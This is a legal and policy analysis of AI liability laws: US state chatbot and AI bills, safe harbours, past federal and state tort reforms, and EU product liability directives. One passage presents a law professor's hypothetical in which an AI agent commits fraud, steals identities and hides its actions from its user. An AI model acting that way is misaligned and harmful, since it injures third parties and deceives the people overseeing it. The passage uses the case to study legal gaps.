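Most bills die in committee, often because the chair never calls a vote. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) tracked 210 bills that could affect private AI companies in 2025, and 20 passed their legislatures. Chatbot bills have done slightly better. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) counts more than 100 bills on companion chatbots that year and 14 laws by July.

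In California, a bill that would cost the state more than a modest amount goes to the "suspense file" of an appropriations committee. Twice a year, each committee rules on hundreds of these bills in a single hearing and usually stops a quarter to a third of them, with little explanation. A bill that creates new lawsuits costs the courts money, so it will probably face this hearing. A bill also needs the votes of a majority of all members, so legislators can help defeat it without openly opposing it by not voting. Colorado's constitution, by contrast, entitles every bill to a committee vote.

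Bills that would let people sue have failed at several of these stages. Rhode Island's S0358, which would make developers liable to people who never used their systems, did not get out of a Senate committee in 2025. Ryan, Vance and Boley (2026), in *2026 State AI Bills That Could Expand Liability, Insurance Risk*, describe Florida's SB 482, which would have let minors and their guardians sue chatbot companies for up to $10,000 per violation. Florida didn't enact it. They also describe Michigan's SB 760, which would allow punitive damages when a chatbot harms a child. The state Senate passed it in April 2026, but it will lapse at the end of the year unless the House passes it too.

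Governors veto some bills. California Governor Gavin Newsom has typically vetoed about one in seven, and the state's legislature last overrode a veto around 1980. MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) reports that Arizona's governor vetoed a companion chatbot bill in June. But a veto may delay the sponsors by only a year. In 2025 Newsom vetoed a bill limiting the use of software to discipline or fire workers, and in September 2026 he signed a different version.

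Delay can be harder to notice than defeat because the legislature appears to have acted. It may pass a bill that only orders a study, as Tennessee and Virginia did in 2026, or set a distant effective date and later postpone it. An official may also promise not to enforce the law strictly at first.

### California: a veto and two quick laws

California State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It would have required developers of AI models that cost over $100 million to train to take reasonable care against disasters such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage. Only officials could have enforced that duty. In August Wiener limited the attorney general's power to seek penalties before any harm occurred, and both chambers passed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, objecting that it based strict standards on a model's size without considering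 whether the model was used in a high-risk setting (Xinhua, *California enacts new AI auditing laws*, 2026).

SB 1047 would have given injured people no right to sue, but they might have cited a breach of its duty of care as evidence of carelessness, just as the families suing OpenAI cite breaches of California's criminal laws. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year after the veto and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying weakened SB 53 and that safety and liability provisions were dropped to get it passed.

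California enacted two AI liability bills, AB 316 and SB 243, in about nine months. Legislators introduced both in January 2025, Governor Newsom signed them on October 13, and they took effect on January 1, 2026.

AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system acted autonomously. Few lawyers would have expected that defence to succeed. A defendant can still dispute causation, argue that the injury was unforeseeable or blame someone else. The law creates no new claim and otherwise leaves tort law unchanged.

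SB 243 covers companion chatbots, which imitate a relationship with the user. Operators must make clear that the chatbot is not human if users might think otherwise, must have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and must take extra precautions with children. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to comply and for damages of at least $1,000 per violation, plus lawyers' fees. The law does not mention wrong medical advice, so the woman with the damaged liver could not sue under it. Adam Raine's parents can't either, because their son died eight months before it took effect.

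Lawmakers returned to the subject in 2026 with SB 1119, named Adam's Law. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, say it is the only US law that requires companion chatbot operators to assess the risks to children and undergo independent safety audits. The law also sets default limits on how long a child can chat and requires operators to alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. A child who suffers actual harm can sue, or a parent can sue on the child's behalf. WilmerHale found no other new right to sue in that session's AI and privacy bills, and the others leave enforcement to officials.

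OpenAI supported SB 1119, according to *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media* (Lecher, 2026). A company that already faces dozens of suits may prefer duties written in a statute to a jury's view of what is reasonable. OpenAI also had reason to fear a stricter law. After Newsom vetoed an earlier children's chatbot bill in 2025, the bill's backers proposed putting their own version to the voters, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). Engine advocates for startups and opposes many of these laws.

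Another 2026 bill, AB 2575, covered hospital software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment, which a clinician can overrule. It would have stopped both the developer and the hospital from defending a suit by pointing to the clinician's choice. Newsom vetoed it on September 30, according to Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026).

### Colorado's AI act and its postponements

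Colorado passed the first broad state AI law, SB 24-205, in about a month. Governor Jared Polis signed it on May 17, 2024, and asked legislators in a letter to improve it before it was due to take effect on February 1, 2026. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. Lyons (2025) points out in *The Risks of AI-Specific Liability Regimes* that even a company that met all the requirements would have gained only a presumption of reasonable care, which the state could rebut. Only the attorney general could sue under the act.

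The legislature failed to agree on changes in its 2025 session. In a special session that August, it postponed the act's effective date to June 30, 2026. Opponents then challenged the act in federal court, the US Department of Justice joined them, and the court paused enforcement. On May 14, 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which repealed the act before its duty of care had applied to anyone and replaced it with a weaker law. The new law relies mainly on notices and disclosure, takes effect on January 1, 2027, and again leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

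Companies have since asked for more time. The attorney general published draft rules in August and a revised draft in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce that no duty under the rules should apply until a year after their final publication. The attorney general had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" at first. Crenshaw objected that this promise doesn't bind the state. That is true, but the promise will probably still soften enforcement in the first months.

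Colorado originally allowed 20 months for preparation, which included a full legislative session, and the extension included another. Opponents needed to succeed in only one of these sessions. California's SB 243 took effect without postponement 80 days after it was signed, and the legislature was not in session during that time.

### The chatbot laws of 2026

New York and California regulated companion chatbots in 2025. By September 2026, twelve states had such laws, according to *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The other ten are Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island and Washington. All twelve require chatbots to disclose that they are AI and providers to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. Nine states' laws do not take effect until 2027.

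Some of these laws let people sue. Oregon's SB 1546 sets damages of $1,000 per violation, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). In Washington, a breach of HB 2225 counts as an unfair practice under the state's consumer protection statute. Consumers can sue under that statute for their actual losses and lawyers' fees, and a court can increase the damages by a limited amount (Mayer Brown, 2026). SB 243 and New Hampshire's HB 143 also let people sue and came before Oregon's law, though Engine calls Oregon's the first chatbot law with a private right of action. The New Hampshire law took effect in January 2026 and covers chatbots that encourage children to harm themselves, use drugs or commit violence, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026).

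New York has passed two laws that only officials can enforce. The first, from 2025, allows the attorney general to seek up to $15,000 a day. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the second on October 28, 2026. It prohibits a dozen kinds of chatbot behaviour with children, and the attorney general can ask a court for damages, the destruction of data or the shutdown of the chatbot (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*).

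| Bill | Introduced | Governor's decision | In force | Who can sue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | February 2024 | Vetoed September 2024 | Never | Officials |
| Colorado SB 24-205 | April 2024 | Signed May 2024 | Never | Officials |
| California AB 316 | January 2025 | Signed October 2025 | January 2026 | No new right to sue |
| California SB 243 | January 2025 | Signed October 2025 | January 2026 | Injured people |
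| Washington HB 2225 | January 2026 | Signed March 2026 | January 2027 | Injured people, officials |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Early 2026 | Signed March 2026 | January 2027 | Injured people |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Spring 2026 | Signed May 2026 | January 2027 | Officials |
| California SB 1119 | February 2026 | Signed September 2026 | 2027 or later | Harmed children and their parents |
| California AB 2575 | February 2026 | Vetoed September 2026 | Never | No new right to sue |
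| New York S9051B | Early 2026 | Signed October 2026 | January 2027 | Officials |

Successful bills have usually been signed by the governor three to nine months after introduction and taken effect after about a year. Lawyers' counts of enacted chatbot laws differ, depending on which chatbots they include. Engine also lists a Tennessee statute, SB 1493, with a right to sue for $150,000 and criminal penalties for some kinds of chatbot training, but none of the other surveys mentions it.

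The laws generally apply to the operator, the organisation that offers the chatbot to the public, no matter who built the underlying model (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Chatbot laws*). If a pharmacy chain offered a companion chatbot based on another company's model, the chain would have to comply, though the developer might still be liable under common law.

A legislature can bar plaintiffs from citing a violation of a statute in a negligence suit. The effect of a chatbot law on tort cases therefore depends partly on any clause about its use in private suits, as well as on whether it creates a right to sue.

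### Safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company that meets an approved standard. It can be a complete defence, a presumption that the company took reasonable care, or a limit on punitive damages. Republican-led AI bills often focus on such protections, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *State AI Legislation Report* (2025).

In 2018 Ohio passed a law that gives companies a defence against some data breach suits if they follow a recognised cybersecurity framework. Utah and Connecticut passed versions of it in 2021, and Iowa did in 2023. Florida's governor vetoed a similar bill in 2024. These laws spread slowly even though businesses wanted them and injured people rarely organise to oppose them.

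The main AI version was California's SB 813, which Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. It offered a defence to developers certified by private, state-approved certifiers. Opponents argued that companies would choose lenient certifiers and that injured people would bear the losses from the certifiers' mistakes. The law Newsom signed on September 9, 2026 sets up a system for designating independent organisations to check AI systems, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). Neither StateScoop nor Xinhua mentions a shield against lawsuits. A certificate could still help a company persuade a jury that it had been careful.

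Texas passed an AI law in 2025 that prohibits certain harmful uses. It gives companies a defence if they follow a recognised risk framework or discover a violation through their own testing. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, so the defence does not apply to private negligence claims. A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have gone much further by shielding developers of the largest models from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as they had published safety reports. OpenAI backed it, but the legislature instead passed SB 315, which requires yearly outside audits from 2028. OpenAI endorsed that bill too.

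No state appears to have given developers of general-purpose AI a defence to ordinary injury suits. Companies are instead getting much of what they ask for through laws that do not create a right to sue.

### Florida's proposal on crimes

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, announced a proposal on September 8, 2026 to punish companies whose chatbots help people commit crimes. The proposal would apply to companies with "practical control" over a chatbot's design, training, deployment and safety settings, according to WUWF's *AG Uthmeier seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). Courts could impose large fines, order payments to victims, appoint a monitor or suspend the company's activity in the state.

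Unlike most chatbot laws, the proposal would cover developers that never deal with the public, because they may still control training. Victims would depend on prosecutors for these payments. Uthmeier has investigated OpenAI over the shooting at Florida State University, but a new criminal law could not apply to events before its passage.

The proposal needs a legislator to sponsor it as a bill. Florida's next regular session runs for 60 days from March 2, 2027, so a law could take effect that summer or autumn at the earliest. The legislature declined to pass SB 482 in 2026, even though the bill concerned children, the subject on which the parties agree most. This proposal seems more likely to fail than to pass on its first attempt.

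### The tort reforms of the 1980s

State legislatures have sometimes changed liability rules at nearly the same time. Between 1984 and 1986 insurers sharply raised the price of liability cover or stopped selling it to some customers, including cities, doctors and day-care centres. Businesses, insurers and local governments blamed lawsuits, while plaintiffs' lawyers and consumer groups blamed the insurers, which had competed on price while interest rates were high and then lost money when rates fell. Most legislatures passed some limit on tort claims in 1986, and by 1988 nearly every state had.

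The most common change was to joint and several liability, the rule that lets an injured person collect the whole award from any one of several wrongdoers. For example, if a driver with no money and a city with bad road signs together cause a crash, the injured person can collect the whole award from the city. By the end of the 1980s, about thirty states had limited or abolished the rule. California's voters abolished it for damages such as pain and suffering through a ballot initiative in June 1986.

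A majority of states adopted the change within about three years of the start of the insurance crisis, faster than courts adopted strict products liability. A few states had already restricted the existing rule in the 1970s, though, and counting from then, majority adoption took more than ten years. Either way, the crisis explains most of the speed. City officials and doctors testified in every state capital at about the same time, lobbyists could offer a short amendment to an existing rule, and the change didn't require a new agency or a tax increase.

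General caps on damages for pain and suffering did not spread as far. Fewer than half the states have adopted one, and some state supreme courts struck them down as violations of the right to a jury trial or to a remedy. Florida's court did so in 1987, a year after the legislature passed the cap, Washington's in 1989, and Illinois's in 1997. A state law shielding AI developers from injury suits could also be struck down, especially if it gave victims nothing in exchange.

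Drake treats these reforms as a reaction against the expansion of liability in the 1960s. For AI the order may be different, because companies already have lobbyists in every large state capital while states are still passing narrow laws that widen liability. If AI insurance suddenly became more expensive, or insurers refused to cover AI, those lobbyists could gain allies, as supporters of the earlier reforms did during the insurance crisis in 1986.

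### How statutes spread among the states

Political scientists have measured the spread of statutes since 1969, when Jack Walker published a study of 88 state programmes. He found that states took an average of about 52 years to adopt programmes that began in the late nineteenth century, but about 26 years to adopt those that began after 1930. States copied regional leaders such as New York and California. Virginia Gray showed in 1973 that adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up as many states copy one another, then slowing again. In 1990 Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry studied state lotteries and found that a state was more likely to adopt one when its neighbours had, and when its own finances and politics favoured it.

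These findings apply less well to court-made rules. In 1981, Bradley Canon and Lawrence Baum reported much less regular patterns in how state courts adopted 23 tort doctrines that favoured plaintiffs. A legislator can copy a neighbouring state's statute in the next session, but a court must wait for someone to bring a suitable case.

Data breach laws are a more recent guide to how quickly a law can spread between states. California passed the first in 2002, requiring companies to tell people when hackers stole their personal data. Other states did little until 2005, when the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed a large theft of such data. More than thirty states had a similar law by the end of 2006, about four years after California's, and the last state passed one in 2018.

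Companion chatbot laws are spreading at a similar pace. New York passed the first in spring 2025, and eleven states followed within about sixteen months. If a dozen more pass one in 2027, the total would be close to 26, so a majority of states could have one by 2028. The subject appeals to both parties. Brennen finds that, among the states that enacted such laws in 2026, Democrats controlled both the legislature and the governor's office in six and Republicans controlled both in eight. He suggests that a presidential order against state AI laws may have steered legislators towards child safety, which the order exempts.

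The right to sue is spreading more slowly than chatbot laws themselves. California, New Hampshire, Oregon and Washington have clearly adopted one for some chatbot injuries. Later states may leave it out, as happened with privacy laws. California's general privacy statute of 2018 lets consumers sue over data breaches, but none of the nearly twenty states that later passed general privacy statutes included a right to sue. Legislators who copy a law often keep its duties but drop the right to sue, which businesses fear most. A forecaster should therefore count chatbot laws and rights to sue separately.

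### Whether AI needs its own liability statutes

Daniel Lyons, a law professor, argues that AI doesn't need extra rules. He says a job applicant rejected because of race suffers the same harm whether a prejudiced manager, a bad spreadsheet or an algorithm made the decision, and discrimination law already covers all three. He thinks extra rules would discourage companies from using AI even where it would be fairer than the people it replaced, and that startups and charities, unlike large firms, couldn't afford the audits and lawyers. He prefers Utah's approach, in which a company can't excuse a breach of consumer law by blaming its AI. Kevin Frazier, in AI Frontiers, adds that companies may respond to special duties with "accountability theatre", producing paperwork without making their systems safer.

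Much of Lyons's argument concerns discrimination laws such as Colorado's, where a general rule already establishes what conduct is wrong and who can be sued. AB 316 is close to what he recommends because it leaves the ordinary rules in place and stops defendants from using the AI as an excuse.

His argument is weaker where the general rule depends on a person's fault and no person was at fault. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who helped draft the Rhode Island bill, gives an example in *The case for AI liability* (2025), a reply to Frazier. A user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent sends fraudulent emails, steals strangers' identities and hides what it has done, so a careful user would not have noticed. To recover under existing law, the strangers would have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken and that would have prevented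 the theft, which they may not be able to do.

Under the Rhode Island bill, plaintiffs would instead prove that the agent's conduct would be a tort if a human had done it, and that neither the user nor any company that modified the system intended the conduct or could reasonably have foreseen it. The developer would then pay. Some torts require a state of mind, such as an intent to deceive. A jury could presume the agent had that state of mind if it would infer it from the same conduct in a person, and the developer could try to rebut the presumption.

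Weil also expects courts in negligence cases to examine too few of a developer's decisions. When a driver hits a pedestrian, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but rarely whether the trip was worth the risk or a lighter car would have been enough. He expects them likewise to ask whether a developer followed standard safety practices, but not whether it should have built the system at all. Lyons and Frazier object that rules would differ between states, and Weil answers that strict liability has no compliance steps that could vary. He is right about audits and paperwork, but the size of awards and the available defences would still differ.

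Lyons writes that if AI exposes a gap in the law's protection, the law is at fault. He and Weil could agree on a statute limited to such gaps, and they differ mainly on how common the gaps are. Ramakrishnan, who favours negligence, also thinks that some victims would have no remedy under current doctrine. But most suits so far come from users or their families, who can at least point to a company's testing and design choices. The Rhode Island bill would not have helped the woman with the damaged liver, because she used the chatbot herself. If she had passed the wrong dose on to her sister, the sister might have had a claim.

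## What Congress has passed on liability, and how long it took

Congress could settle the law on AI injuries in every state with a single statute. For about twenty years some members tried to do that for defective products, and failed each time. The liability laws Congress has passed mostly protect one industry or cover one kind of event, and it passed the fastest in eleven days. The European Union did legislate a general rule on defective products, but that took eleven years from first draft to adoption.

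### The general products liability bills

The federal effort began with the same rise in insurance premiums that led to the Commerce Department's model act for the states. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Ford administration's task force reported in November 1977 that insurers had set premiums irrationally, that some products were less safe than they could have been, and that the outcomes of injury suits were uncertain. Changing tort law would have mainly addressed the uncertainty about suits.

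Representative John LaFalce of New York introduced the draft and final versions of the model act as federal bills. The House held hearings but passed neither. In 1981 Congress instead allowed manufacturers to insure themselves in groups across state lines, without changing state tort law.

Senator Robert Kasten of Wisconsin took up the cause in 1982, and a general bill came before almost every Congress for the next sixteen years. Most versions would have limited punitive damages (extra damages meant to punish the defendant), restricted joint and several liability, and barred lawsuits over machines past a certain age. The Reagan administration wanted to go further, and in 1986 its working group recommended limiting lawyers' fees and capping damages for losses such as pain and suffering at $100,000.

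Under Senate rules, 60 of the 100 senators must vote to end debate, a step called cloture, before most bills can come to a final vote. The general bill failed despite majority support, with 58 votes for cloture in 1992 and 57 in 1994.

Republicans then won both chambers, and the House passed a broad bill, H.R. 956, in March 1995, but the Senate wanted a narrower one. The Congressional Record's *Commonsense Product Liability and Legal Reform Act* (1995) records senators still debating rival substitutes on May 8, two days before they passed their own version. Negotiators took until the next spring to combine the two bills. *Product Liability Law in the Federal Arena* gives the final votes as 59 to 40 in the Senate and 259 to 158 in the House. President Clinton vetoed the bill on May 2, 1996, and the House fell more than twenty votes short of the two-thirds needed to override him.

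The sponsors tried again in 1997. Their new bill kept a cap on punitive damages that Clinton had opposed, according to Packaging World's *The 'slimy' side of FQPA* (1997). In 1998 they agreed on a weaker version with the White House, but 51 senators voted to end debate on it, short of the 60 needed. No general bill has come close to becoming law since.

### Why the general bills failed

In a letter to congressional leaders before the final votes in 1996, Clinton called the bill "an unwarranted intrusion on state authority". He also objected that it would replace state rules that favoured injured people while leaving in place stricter state limits on their claims. Organisations of state judges and legislators opposed federal bills too. Their opposition was awkward for Republican sponsors, who usually argued for leaving more to the states.

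The sponsors' main answer was that companies selling nationwide needed one set of rules. The Congressional Research Service thought a federal statute would produce less uniformity than the sponsors hoped. A national deadline for suing would be the same everywhere, but each state and federal court would interpret a standard for punitive damages on its own unless the Supreme Court ruled on its meaning, and even then juries would apply it differently.

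Clinton also objected to particular provisions, including one that would have ended joint liability for pain and suffering. Under that provision, if a jury held a pharmacy chain and the developer of its chatbot equally to blame for the liver damage in the painkiller example, and the chain went bankrupt, the woman could collect only half of her award for pain and suffering. Clinton argued that this would be hardest on children, the elderly and women, according to Packaging World. People who earn little can claim little for lost wages, so pain and suffering makes up more of what they recover.

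Manufacturers and insurers lobbied for the bills, while trial lawyers and consumer groups lobbied against them. Both sides had money and members in every state, and both expected to fight over the subject for decades. Senator Lauch Faircloth of North Carolina said a veto would put Clinton on the side of a special interest, the trial lawyers (Congressional Record, *Common Sense Product Liability Reform Act*). Clinton's position explains only part of the outcome, because the bills had been failing in the Senate long before he could veto one. The two sides were evenly matched, and opponents needed only 41 senators to block a bill.

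Manufacturers' need for a federal law also became less urgent. Most states limited tort claims during the insurance crisis of 1986, and premiums fell soon afterwards. By the time a general bill reached a president, state legislatures had already given companies part of what they wanted.

### Seven narrower statutes

Clinton signed four laws that limited liability in particular industries or situations. One of them, the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998, protects companies that supply raw materials and parts for medical implants. Its text had been a section of the bill he vetoed two years earlier.

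The seven statutes below are the best known. Each duration runs from the event that seems to have started the effort until the president signed the bill.

| Statute | Trigger | Time to enactment | Effect on state claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price-Anderson Act, 1957 | Congress opens nuclear power to private firms, 1954 | 3 years | Caps the total payable for one accident |
| National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act, 1986 | Alarm over the whooping cough vaccine, 1982 | 4½ years | Sends victims to a no-fault fund first; limits later suits |
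| General Aviation Revitalization Act, 1994 | Cessna stops making small piston planes, 1986 | 8 years | Ends most claims 18 years after a small plane's delivery |
| Section 230, 1996 | Trial ruling against Prodigy, 1995 | Under 9 months | Bars most claims over what users post |
| Y2K Act, 1999 | First suit over the date bug, 1997 | 2 years | Limits damages and adds a waiting period; excludes injuries and deaths |
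| Air Transportation Safety and System Stabilization Act, 2001 | Attacks of September 11 | 11 days | Caps airlines' liability; offers a fund to people who give up suing |
| Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, 2005 | Cities begin suing gun makers, 1998 | 7 years | Bars most suits over crimes committed with guns |

The median time from trigger to law is three years, though some of the triggers are debatable. For example, the Y2K Act's time drops from two years to five months if the count starts with the bill's introduction instead of the first lawsuit.

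In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors, but insurers would cover only about $60 million per reactor. A government study in 1957 estimated that the worst possible accident could cause $7 billion in property damage, and the companies would not build without protection from liability. The Price-Anderson Act required them to buy the available insurance, promised up to $500 million more from the government, and barred victims from recovering more than the total. State law still decided who was liable. The Supreme Court upheld the cap in 1978. Congress has renewed the act repeatedly, and most of the money would now come from reactor operators, who have promised to contribute after an accident.

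The vaccine act also grew out of problems with insurance and supply. A television documentary in 1982 linked the whooping cough vaccine to brain damage, parents sued, and by the end of 1984 only one company was still selling the combined vaccine in the United States. Under the act, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, most victims must first seek compensation in a federal court, where they don't have to prove fault and can receive no more than $250,000 for pain and suffering. The House committee hoped that quick and fairly generous awards would keep most people from going on to sue. A victim who rejects the result can still sue under state law, but in 2011 the Supreme Court held that the act bars every claim that a vaccine's design was defective.

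The small aircraft bill took longer to pass because it gave injured people nothing in return. American makers delivered about 18,000 light planes in 1978 and fewer than a thousand in 1994, and they blamed lawsuits over planes that had been flying for decades. Trial lawyers disputed the cause, pointing out that a recession and a glut of used planes had also hurt sales. The compromise barred suits against makers once a plane was 18 years old. It applies only to planes with fewer than 20 seats that are not in scheduled service, and it exempts cases in which the maker hid a known danger from the regulator.

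Section 230 began as a response to a single trial ruling. Prodigy, an online service, advertised that it screened its message boards for offensive posts. In May 1995 a New York judge held that this screening made Prodigy a publisher, and that a brokerage firm could therefore sue it over an anonymous user's posts. The ruling bound no other court. Within weeks Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, introduced a bill to reverse it, and in August the House voted 420 to 4 to attach their text to a large telecommunications bill. President Clinton signed the package in February 1996. Few people had yet suffered serious harm from online posts, so no group of victims existed to oppose Section 230. In 1997 a federal appeals court read the protection broadly, holding that it also bars negligence claims against a company that knew about a harmful post and left it up.

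The Y2K bill had a fixed deadline, the start of 2000. In 1997 a Michigan grocer sued the supplier of cash registers that failed on credit cards expiring in 2000, and software companies feared thousands of similar suits. The bill's Senate sponsors lost votes to end debate, then narrowed the bill until enough Democrats agreed to support it. The law did not cover personal injury and wrongful death claims, whose plaintiffs would have drawn the most sympathy from juries.

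After September 11, 2001, insurers cancelled part of the airlines' cover, and the airlines said they might have to stop flying. Congress capped their liability for the attacks at the insurance they already had and created a fund for the injured and the families of those killed. The fund eventually paid about $7 billion, and about 97 per cent of the bereaved families chose it over a lawsuit.

Gun makers waited seven years for Congress to protect them from lawsuits by cities and counties. New Orleans sued them in October 1998, and more than thirty other cities and counties followed. In April 2003, the House passed a bill to stop the suits. In March 2004, opponents in the Senate attached gun control amendments, and the sponsors voted down their own bill. Republicans gained four Senate seats that November, and the Senate passed a new version with 65 votes in the summer of 2005.

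### What made the fast ones fast

Nuclear power companies, vaccine makers and airlines could credibly say they would stop supplying something the public needed. They also offered injured people money in exchange for weaker legal claims. That offer softened trial lawyers' opposition and gave some victims' families a reason to support the bills, as the parents' group behind the vaccine act did. Gun and small-plane makers offered no such exchange and waited longest for a law.

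Section 230 is different because it gave injured people nothing and still passed in under nine months. It passed quickly because it was part of a bill that most of Congress wanted and because it had no organised opponents. But protection passed as part of a larger bill doesn't always last. In November 2002, someone added liability protection for makers of vaccine ingredients to the Homeland Security Act shortly before it passed. Parents who blamed one such ingredient for their children's autism already had suits pending. Critics noticed the provision, and Congress repealed it three months later.

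The narrow laws also fit a longer pattern. *AI Federalism* (Bullock 2025) reviews how Congress divided authority over railroads, aircraft, electricity, nuclear power and the internet, and finds that it displaced limited categories of state law in stages, after deciding how it wanted to regulate. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for example, overrode state laws on airlines' "rates, routes, or services" but left alone state laws on liability for damaged luggage. Congress can act earlier on liability, as it did when it passed Price-Anderson months before the country's first full-scale nuclear power plant opened. Even then, it settled only the amount of money at stake and left the standard of fault to the states.

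Bullock also mentions the federal law on medical devices, which bars states from imposing requirements that differ from federal ones. Congress passed that rule in 1976, but its effect on lawsuits did not become clear until 2008, when the Supreme Court held that it blocks many tort claims over devices that regulators had approved individually. A safety statute may therefore begin to protect companies from lawsuits long after the debate over it has ended.

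### Bills that failed, and laws that widened liability

A list of enacted statutes makes Congress look quicker than it is, because it leaves out the bills that failed. A July 2005 Congressional Research Service survey listed seventeen pending bills that would have affected products liability. Only the Senate's firearms bill appears to have become law. Several of the seventeen were duplicates, so the success rate was somewhat better than one in seventeen, but Congress passed none of the bills on most of the subjects listed.

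One failed bill would have banned suits that blame food companies for customers' obesity. The House passed it in 2004, but the Senate never did. The House has also voted repeatedly to cap damages for medical malpractice, and the Senate has never passed those caps either.

Asbestos legislation is a more serious warning, because it failed despite having nearly everything the fast statutes had. Claims had driven dozens of companies into bankruptcy, the Supreme Court had twice urged Congress to act, and the proposed law offered victims a fund. A 2005 House version would have collected $90 billion from the companies being sued and $46 billion from their insurers. In April 2004 supporters failed to end debate in the Senate, and a 2006 attempt also fell short of 60 votes. The parties had accepted the principle of replacing lawsuits with a fund, but could not agree on its size or who should pay.

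All seven statutes in the table protect defendants, but Congress has occasionally widened liability, usually after a visible disaster. It passed the Superfund law in December 1980, about two years after New York declared an emergency at Love Canal, a neighbourhood built beside a chemical dump. The law makes polluters pay to clean up a site even if they were careful. To get enough votes, its sponsors dropped a provision that would have compensated people who had fallen ill.

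The Oil Pollution Act is the closer parallel to strict liability for AI, because it lets private people claim their losses without proving carelessness. Congress had argued over such a law for more than a decade, partly because the House and Senate disagreed about whether it should override state liability rules. The grounding of the *Exxon Valdez* in March 1989 broke the deadlock, and the law took effect 17 months later. Its savings clause lets states impose more liability, which made the bill acceptable to coastal states.

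### Strict liability by legislation in Europe

In Europe, strict products liability came mainly from a directive, a law that requires EU member states to reach a given result through their own legislation, a step called transposition. The directive was prompted by thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children around 1960. Under the law of the time, many of their parents could not prove that the makers had been careless.

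| Step | First directive | Second directive |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 1974 | – |
| Formal proposal | September 1976 | September 2022 |
| Adoption | July 1985 | October 2024 |
| Deadline for national law | July 1988 | December 2026 |
| Years from proposal to deadline | 12 | 4 |

In 1985 every national government had to agree, and they reached agreement by leaving some choices to each state. For example, each could decide whether a maker could escape liability by showing that science could not have revealed the defect at the time of sale. Only three of the twelve members, the United Kingdom, Greece and Italy, met the 1988 deadline. By the time Germany passed its law in late 1989, a majority of the members had one. France passed its law in 1998, after the EU's Court of Justice had ruled against it for the delay.

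The first national law came in the United Kingdom in 1987, 13 years after the first draft, and a majority of countries followed in under three more years. American courts took less time to get from Prosser's 1960 article to *Greenman*, but the full spread across the United States took about as long. European manufacturers had less to fear than American ones because juries and punitive damages played almost no part in European cases, and public health systems already paid most medical bills. Many of these manufacturers also sold across borders and could see some use in common rules.

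### The 2024 directive and software

The second directive replaced the first and took a third as long to get from proposal to deadline. It revised a rule that every member state already had, and since 1987 such laws have needed the approval of a large majority of governments rather than all of them.

The main change for AI is that software now counts as a product, whether people install it, buy it inside a device or use it over the internet. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, notes that the directive expressly treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers, and exempts free open-source software only when its developers supply it outside a business. A manufacturer is also liable for defects that arise after the sale because of updates it controls or because it failed to issue a security update it should have.

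Welingelichte Kringen's *Wist een software-update je foto's?* (2026) lists other changes that would matter to a chatbot's user. Victims can now claim for medically recognised psychological injury and for lost private data. A court can order the company to hand over evidence and presume a defect if the company refuses. No contract can exclude the liability. Victims must still prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, though a court may presume either when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The directive does not cover money lost without an injury, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), so it would not help a customer whose AI agent made a bad purchase.

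The woman who took three times the safe dose would have a much easier start in Germany than in California, because nobody could argue that a chatbot is a service. But she might still face the problem raised by the mushroom guide. In 2021 the Court of Justice ruled against a reader of an Austrian newspaper that had advised leaving grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The reader's skin had reacted badly, but the court held that wrong advice did not make the printed paper a defective product. The new directive's introduction likewise says that information is not a product. A court would have to decide whether a wrong dose is information or a failure of the software that generated it. The second seems more natural for a chatbot, which composes the advice itself.

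### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

On the same day in September 2022, the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, published a second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, which covered claims based on fault. It would have let courts presume that a company's breach of a duty of care caused the AI system's harmful output, and let victims demand records about high-risk systems. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law and help European businesses compete, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*.

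Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* that Europe's new software liability does not cover AI systems because the Europeans had recently retreated from the idea. Europe did withdraw one proposal, but the directive it passed does cover AI systems.

The two proposals had the same sponsor and the same starting date. One updated a familiar rule, while the other would have changed how national courts handle fault, which EU member states, like American states, regard as their own business. Opponents of the second proposal could also argue that the AI Act, the EU's safety law for AI, was sufficient.

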